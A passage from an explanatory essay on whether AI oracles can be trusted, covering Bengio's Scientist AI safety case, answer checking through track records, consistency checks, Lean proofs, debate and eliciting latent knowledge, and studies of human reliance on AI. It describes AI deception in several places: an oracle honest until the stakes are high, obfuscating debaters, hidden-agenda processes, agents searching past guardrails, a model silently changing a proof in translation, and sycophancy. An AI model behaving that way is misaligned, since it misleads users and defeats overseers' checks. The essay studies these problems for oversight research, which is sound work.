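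| What the safety case needs | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| Data that separate facts from claims | Requirements, but no finished algorithm |
| A training objective that only the exact posterior satisfies perfectly | A requirement for future designs |
| Few dangerous predictors among those with similar error | A geometric argument, not yet established for any particular harm |
| Training that doesn't greatly increase their share | An assumption, which consequence invariance makes more plausible |
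| An exact posterior that is safe behind the guardrail | Something to check or assume for each use |
| A prior and data that nobody chose in order to steer the system | An assumption |

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that training leaves the dangerous share low. If the predictor eventually gets close enough to the exact posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the finished system is safe too. This argument does not cover the system's safety before then.

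The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use accurate answers to do harm. Its measure of danger depends on the posterior, not on reality, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. It also excludes users who craft questions to trick the system, groups of predictors that interact, and agents that people build around a predictor.

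*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is reasonable in one respect, because the same training target serves both. But a guardrail that withholds answers makes an oracle less useful, and nobody has yet measured how a full-sized Scientist AI would perform.

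### Would rarity survive training?

Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. So the rarity of dangerous predictors is reassuring only if training doesn't find those too. Bengio and colleagues reply that training has a signal that favours accuracy but none that favours danger. They accept that a property that training favours might happen to correlate with danger, and they suggest running experiments to look for such links.

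Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

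Whether the errors are independent matters a great deal, though, because neural networks apply what they learn in one case to similar cases. A single false belief, such as that gentle messages never hurt anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 learned this belief, the chance of all of them occurring would be about one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues do require training to include enough questions about safety that an error this broad would show up in the predictor's score. But they concede that the rarity argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error.

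The argument is even weaker when one answer is enough to cause harm, because the theorem covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. A weapon design, or a program that someone runs without understanding it, might cause harm through a single misjudgement.

Measuring $R$ would be difficult too. The most relevant predictors are accurate ones, which are too rare to find by generating networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics instead. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that they are rare there, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

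### Modelling an agent without becoming one

A system that predicts people well must represent their plans and lies, and if it can predict a schemer well, it can write what a schemer would write. Contextualisation is meant to keep such predictions separate from the system's own answers. It makes "What would this fraudster say about the company?" and "Is the company solvent?" different kinds of question, and a good model of fraudsters helps answer both.

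Bengio and colleagues consider a more worrying case, in which a process with its own aims develops inside the network and hides behind sensible explanations. They argue that it would have to either reveal itself in those explanations or make coordinated errors, which are unlikely under their theorem. They don't claim to have solved the general problem of finding out what a model has learned, since some of that may never take the form of sentences.

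As a further precaution for a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest accepting only factual questions and barring questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Read literally, the rule would also bar asking whether a government will call an election or the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates. AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on these kinds of questions, so an oracle under this rule would lose much of its value.

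### Turning the predictor into an agent

A programmer can turn a good predictor into an agent with very little code. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carries out the one most likely to succeed. The whole system then pursues the goal, even though the predictor still has no goals of its own.

Wiblin raised this objection with Bengio, who replied that LawZero intends to do exactly this. The program would also check how likely each action is to cause harm and reject the risky ones. The goals would then be in code that people can read instead of hidden in a network.

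A program that searches through many actions will tend to find ones whose danger the guardrail underestimates, much as the search for a highly rated flood plan found the flawed one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail is "hopeless" against an agent trained specifically to defeat it. He proposes that the developer train the agent and the guardrail together, have the predictor estimate how reliable its own answers are, and keep the agent away from actions where that estimate is low. The published theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

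None of this restrains someone who obtains the predictor and removes the guardrail. Bengio said he now thinks a dictatorship or other extreme concentration of power is more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the latter.

### Too late, or not good enough

Branwen's argument implies that a predictor that can't act will fall behind, because it can't run experiments or gather information. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold search databases and run programs, as long as the results are used only as evidence for the question at hand. Bengio adds that the predictor can learn from records of what other agents did, and can estimate which experiment would teach people most. But many current systems improve by training on the results of their own actions, and developers couldn't train the predictor that way without losing the safety argument.

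Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than a language model of the same size, because a system that learns causes should cope better when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that companies would already be investing in the method if it worked better. Bengio answered that they are too focused on competing with each other to try a different approach, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. Neither argument is strong evidence about how the system would perform.

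Money and time are more immediate obstacles. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio estimated that training a full-scale system from scratch would cost billions. LawZero could more cheaply take an existing language model and continue training it on contextualised data, but the mathematical guarantees require a network trained from random settings. The guarantees therefore wouldn't cover the version that could arrive soonest, probably as a guardrail for other companies' agents. That version would also be less capable than the strongest agents, which might fool it. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computing power because its task is narrower.

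Wiblin also asked whether the effort would do more good elsewhere. He said that if ordinary safety work could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would do four times as much good as a perfect method that removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that the Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies now spend.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, so no one has yet measured whether the method makes a system more honest or safer. Bengio described two planned experiments. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and data. In the second, it would gradually retrain a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls without a loss of ability. He also described an early finding that most of the freely available models his team tried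 did worse on standard tests after a little further training, whatever the training data. He suspects that their developers had tuned them to those tests. If so, it will be hard to tell whether LawZero's method reduces a model's real ability.

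## How can people check answers they could not have found themselves?

Nobody can yet design an oracle that is guaranteed to be honest, so people who rely on one have to check its answers. They can sometimes do this even when the oracle knows far more than they do, because many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they work. Some ways of checking require much more of people than others, and the easiest requires only patience.

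### Waiting for the outcome

People can check an oracle's past forecasts against what happened without understanding how the oracle made them. This works for questions that come up often and are answered soon, such as what next week's river levels will be.

It takes more questions than one might expect. Suppose an oracle and a panel of experts answer the same $n$ questions, and the oracle's Brier score is better by $d$ on average. If the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The gap passes the usual 95% test when it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so

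$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $d = 0.01$, this gives about 384 questions. With that many, an oracle whose true advantage was 0.01 would still fail half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Giving that oracle an 80% chance of passing means replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions for the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
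|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 384 | 785 |
| 0.005 | 1,537 | 3,140 |

On these assumptions, a contest with 99 questions, the number that Metaculus's professionals answered in spring 2026, can detect only gaps of about 0.02 or more. Related questions make gaps harder to detect. If the questions come in groups of ten about the same election or war, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the numbers in the table grow by a factor of 3.7.

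People need an even longer track record to check for rare failures. Suppose an oracle has declared 300 dams safe and none has failed. The failure rate among dams it calls safe could still be 1%, because 300 such dams would all survive about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 dams without a failure. For distant events there may be no useful record, because the developers will have replaced the system many times before a forecast about 2050 can be checked.

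People also can't use a good record on easy questions to detect an oracle that, like the hostile chess adviser, is honest until the stakes are high. If they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that they have such an oracle, ten thousand good answers to routine questions leave that chance at 10%, because an honest oracle would have given the same answers. Testers can mix in questions that look high-stakes but whose answers they already know, but this works only if the oracle can't tell which questions are tests. Even an honest oracle may do worse on high-stakes questions, because they are unlike the ones it has practised on.

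### Comparing the answers with each other

If an oracle gives a flood a 60% chance and no flood a 50% chance, at least one of the two forecasts is off by five points or more, whatever the true chance is. Someone who used those forecasts as prices, charging 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it floods and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, would collect $1.10 and pay out $1. Lowering both forecasts by five points improves their combined Brier score by 0.005, whether or not it floods.

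A consistency check like this requires only elementary logic and works on almost any forecast, including those for 2050. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied such checks to forecasting, chess and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, though a record can't get worse. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules, a mistake that people who play worse than the engine can recognize. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

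In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the betting argument to score systems by how much guaranteed profit a trader could make from their contradictions. Systems that allowed less profit also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, so the check gives an early hint of accuracy. It would probably become less useful if developers trained their systems to pass it.

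Consistent answers can still be false. An oracle that wrongly judges a levee to be sound can give coherent forecasts about cracks, floods and insurance claims. Staying consistent is harder for a dishonest oracle, because its false answers must fit together across thousands of related questions. People can make this harder still by questioning separate copies that share no memory, although copies that reason in the same way may all tell the same lie.

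### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof gives much stronger assurance, but only about mathematics and about computer programs with an exact specification. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The kernel isn't a language model, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

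Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, saw such checkers as a practical starting point for safe oracles. They proposed connecting theorem provers to computer algebra systems, which already answer many mathematical questions.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even if every claim holds, 372 families from 4,000 problems is a success rate of about 9%, but a low rate matters little when people can check the results and discard those that fail.

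*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, which a computer can check. The need for such proofs became clear within a day of the release, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, changing proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

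The outside checks reported since then cover only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors. He is mainly worried about the majority without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

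### What the kernel doesn't check

The kernel checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. An engineer might want a proof that a pump controller never lets the water rise above three metres, and receive a valid proof of a statement that does not cover power cuts.

Reading one statement is far less work than reading a long proof, but people often make mistakes when they do it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes formal versions of 50 published theorems that its compilers wrote and reviewed by hand. AI systems then audited the files and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases the formal version was faithful, but the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written. The paper also reports that the maintainers of a public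 collection of 3,604 formal statements have had to accept 511 fixes. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

The written proof may also differ from the one the kernel accepted. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change. The kernel accepted the Lean version, but that is no evidence that the original proof was correct.

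Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof, announced in September, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. One written lemma bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the kernel never checked the argument that mathematicians will read in the paper.

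Two later cases show how little of a proof people now need to read. In November, five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that they mainly compared the code with OpenAI's written claims. He also rejects the claim, made by some, that the result solves half of the official prize problem. A kernel can't settle that dispute, because it is about what the problem means.

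On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof a day later. They ran several independent checkers on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere, which is a sensible precaution with files from any oracle that people don't trust. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed the statement, but the certificate covers it.

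Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand parts of his proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as writing that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Machine-written proofs tend to be cluttered. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's projects with Lean's main library, which people wrote. Of OpenAI's proofs, 40% would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of the library's. Such clutter matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn why a theorem is true, though hardly at all to someone who only needs to know that it is.

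Outside mathematics, a valid proof establishes its conclusion only if its assumptions are true. The flood engineers could get a machine-checked proof that their equations always have a solution, but it wouldn't show that the equations describe the river accurately.

### One system argues, another looks for the flaw

For plans, diagnoses and advice, people usually have to judge an argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping the judge by having two AI systems debate. The systems propose answers and take turns making short statements, and a person then picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Bali. The other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which the traveller might not have considered. The first replies that an express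 service takes two weeks.

The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and the judge has time to check only one. A critic who knows where the mistake is can point to the half that contains it, then the quarter, and reach the faulty step after ten rounds. Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. A judge limited to quick checks (in time polynomial in the size of the problem) can verify answers to problems in the class NP if one system supplies a proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably contains much harder problems, such as working out who wins certain board games on boards of any size.

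"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, each defending a different digit, chose them.

The proof assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake. But a dishonest debater could present 1,000 plausible steps, knowing that at least one is false but not which one. The honest debater can't locate the error either, and if it challenges a step at random, it will nearly always pick a true one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

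Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability, without having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. If the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. A prover that doesn't know which step is false can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong.

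They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent. The guarantee requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays about as likely when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. The 1,000-step chain isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. Even if every step were correct, the honest debater might fail to establish the conclusion. It would then have to look for a more stable argument, and nobody knows how many important truths have one.

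### Does debate help real judges?

Most debate experiments have given the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters who had read a story. Judges answered questions about it correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges scored 88%, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges scored 76%, compared with 48% without help.

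These are large gains, but a story suits debate unusually well, because a debater can settle a point by quoting a line the judge knows to be genuine. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for one side. But on tasks where no text was hidden from the judges, they didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

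Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people on disputed claims about Covid-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics, who began furthest from the truth. All these debaters were much weaker than today's models, and a more skilful debater might be better at finding flaws or just better at hiding them.

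In a simpler scheme, without the contest, one AI system looks for mistakes in another's work. An expert can often confirm a mistake quickly once somebody has pointed it out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool called OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, each on a central problem in its area. Human experts confirmed the errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

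Reviewers who find nothing are much less informative. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found no error in an early draft, and then OSVerify found one that affected three places. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of catching it, all twelve would have missed it only once in 4,096 cases. Most likely the rounds shared a blind spot. OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than some of those that had missed the error, so the way it searched probably mattered more than the strength of the model. (These results come from the tool's own developers, and cases that it missed would be harder to notice.)

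### Getting the system to tell what it knows

An oracle may contain information showing that its answer is wrong or misleading. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of extracting this information. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. A person watching the footage sees a diamond, but the AI may represent the theft internally because it needed to model the thief to predict the footage.

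The owners could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases that people have labelled. The AI could do well in training either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. Both methods give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, so those cases can't distinguish them. If people mislabel 2% of the cases, an AI that reports what it knows will disagree with those labels, while one that predicts people's conclusions will match them all, so training will favour the second. More careful labelling helps, but a sufficiently capable system will still detect some thefts that would fool the best investigators.

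A method for establishing what information an oracle holds would cover every question the oracle can answer, which is more than any other kind of check covers. It would also demand the most of the checker, who would not have that information independently. No known training method is guaranteed to solve this problem.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claims that his planned Scientist AI would avoid part of the problem. He would train it to label statements true, false or unknown, using only example statements whose truth people are sure of. In the vault example, the data would record that the camera showed a diamond, not that the diamond was there, so a fooled observer's label would never be treated as fact.

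Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, the worst such a system could do is answer "unknown" to a question it could have answered, so its confident answers could be trusted. Because future harm is uncertain, he would ask the system how probable the harm is. A statement such as "the chance of a flood is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false, depending on the ideal forecast given the evidence. If the system can't say with confidence that a risk is below some threshold, people should not take that risk.

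This goal is weaker than getting the system to tell everything, but more achievable. There is still no guarantee that it would be met by a system with limited training, and a version that often answered "unknown" would be safe but of little use. The approach also depends on the certified facts being right. Scattered errors may do little harm, but if people consistently certify one kind of falsehood, the system could again learn to predict what they would certify.

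When asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the system's words would drift from their ordinary meanings. He suggested testing whether the system uses words as a normal language model does. Such tests can catch drift in familiar cases, but they could miss it in the vault example, where a normal language model that saw only the footage would also say that the diamond was there.

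## How do decisions change when people rely on a better adviser?

Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets five wrong. The person asking accepts 85 answers and overrides 15. Three of the overrides correct a mistake, and the other 12 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The person ends up with $5 - 3 + 12 = 14$ errors, nearly three times the five they would have had if they had accepted every answer.

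On a yes-or-no question, an override either removes an error or adds one. If someone overrides $k$ answers, and a share $r$ of those answers were wrong, the number of errors changes by

$$k(1-2r)$$

Overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides fall on the adviser's mistakes.

The person in this example is quite good at spotting mistakes. They overrode 60% of the adviser's wrong answers and only about 13% of the right ones. They still added more errors than they corrected, because 95 of the 100 answers were right. With an adviser who gets 30 answers in 100 wrong, the same person would correct 18 errors and add about nine, reducing the total to about 21. They would break even with an adviser who is wrong about 17% of the time. The same person can therefore improve a mediocre adviser's answers but make an excellent adviser's answers worse.

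The rule gives every error equal weight, which isn't always sensible. If an oracle forecasts a dry year and the mayor puts up the flood barrier anyway, she needs to be right only slightly more than one time in ten, because the barrier costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. Overriding the oracle is harder to justify on questions with more than two possible answers, since an override can replace one wrong answer with another.

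### When people and AI decide together

Experiments on people working with AI fit this arithmetic well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

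Combining people with an AI gave better results than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Two tasks from the same research team show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so harmful overrides must have outnumbered helpful ones by about four in every 100 reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. They may be right, but the example of the 15 overrides shows that even someone who judges well will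 find it hard to improve on a strong adviser.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, which includes today's chatbots. AI agents found the 420 papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies now show the same pattern. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments.

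The best controlled evidence on forecasting comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), in which 991 people answered six questions about future events, each with a chatbot to consult. One group's chatbot followed the advice that superforecasters give. Another group's was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that wouldn't give probabilities.

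Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28%. The deliberately flawed one surprisingly helped nearly as much as the good one, partly because of one unusual question. Without that question, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one. But these gains are relative to people who had a weak assistant, and they are much easier to beat than a strong AI that forecasts alone.

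Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, made that harder comparison in a small pilot study using questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Brier scores here are multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would give a score of 25.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
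| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
| The market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who used the AI to check a guess they had already made did worse than a coin toss. This is only weak evidence against a very natural way to use an oracle, because Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, and two of the groups had only nine members. Those who reasoned with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well however they used it.

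### Ignoring good advice, and following bad

In the trial where GPT-4 alone outscored doctors on written cases, its median score was 92%. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, only two points above those who couldn't. They gained little from a much better adviser, even though every doctor whose transcript survived had used it. Goh and colleagues didn't measure why. The doctors may have dismissed good suggestions, or they may have asked poor questions and never received any.

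*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and others gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated its opinion as independent of their own, even though both were based partly on the same image.

How much weight a person should give their own opinion depends on how large their errors are compared with the oracle's, and on how correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent and the person's are typically twice as large, the most accurate weighted average gives the person's opinion one-fifth of the weight. If the errors are the same sizes but have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both have read the same news, the person's opinion should get no weight. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who heard from two AI advisers kept about a third of the weight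 on their own first estimate. With independent errors, that would be right only if their errors were about 1.4 times as large as those of the combined advice.

Giving too much weight to one's own opinion often does little harm, however. If the best possible forecast is 10% and someone who believed 40% moves to 20%, their expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than it could be, compared with 0.09 worse if they had ignored the advice.

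Doctors sometimes make good use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five cases on treating and managing patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

People also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

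Real systems make far fewer mistakes than this simulated one did, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. But training may not protect doctors much against bad advice. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately. Sánchez also cites a study in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it seemed to come from an AI or a human expert.

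The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not reliably tell the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This is evidence that doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, though it could also mean that they paid the chatbot little attention.

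Telling people to trust AI more would reduce the mistakes of the doctors in the GPT-4 trial but increase those of the radiologists. Both groups lacked a way to tell good advice from bad. People who accept every answer from an oracle that is nearly always right would make few errors on average, but those few may include the most serious ones. They could reasonably accept routine answers and check the ones where a mistake would be disastrous or checking is easy.

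### Answers that agree with the asker

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that today's chatbots, at their worst, work out a user's opinion from earlier chats and repeat it back. Training on human ratings encourages this if raters prefer answers that agree with them. In the charity experiment, ChatGPT recommended much smaller donations in conversation than when asked directly, which may be a mild example of sycophancy.

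Flattery from an oracle does more damage the more the user relies on it. Suppose the honest forecast is 10%, the user believes 40%, and a flattering oracle answers 30%. A user who ignores the oracle stays at 40% either way. One who gives it two-thirds of the weight ends up at 33% instead of 20%, and one who relies on it completely ends up at 30% instead of 10%.

Being able to override an oracle also helps little if the oracle flatters its user. People override answers they disagree with, but a flattering oracle is wrong mainly where its user is wrong too. The user may even take the agreement as independent confirmation and become more confident. Something like this seems to have happened to the forecasters in Ming's pilot who checked a prior guess, since Ming describes them as using the model to firm up their reasoning, not to challenge it.

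A user can reduce the risk by asking before stating an opinion, or by having someone else ask. This doesn't help if the system remembers years of conversations with the same person, and that memory is what makes an assistant convenient to rely on.

### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on an adviser may lose the ability to do without it. The best-known evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of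 the later ones.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall. A more recent trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found such polyps in a larger share of procedures while they had the AI, but their rate afterwards was not clearly different from before.

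These results conflict less than they appear to. After adjusting for differences between patients, the Polish team estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 47%. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Both studies could fit a modest loss of skill or a loss that depends on how people use the system.

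Losing a skill matters little if the adviser is always available and always better, as most people find with calculators and long division. The loss matters more if the adviser can fail or go offline, or if people must sometimes judge its answers. The next generation of experts may also never acquire the skill, which a three-month study can't measure.

### Replace your judgement, or weigh the advice?

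Philosophers disagree about how someone should treat the opinion of a source they know to be more reliable than themselves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's view should replace the person's own reasons on the question, rather than be added to them. She adapted this idea, which she calls preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. It applies only when the person has good grounds to think they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

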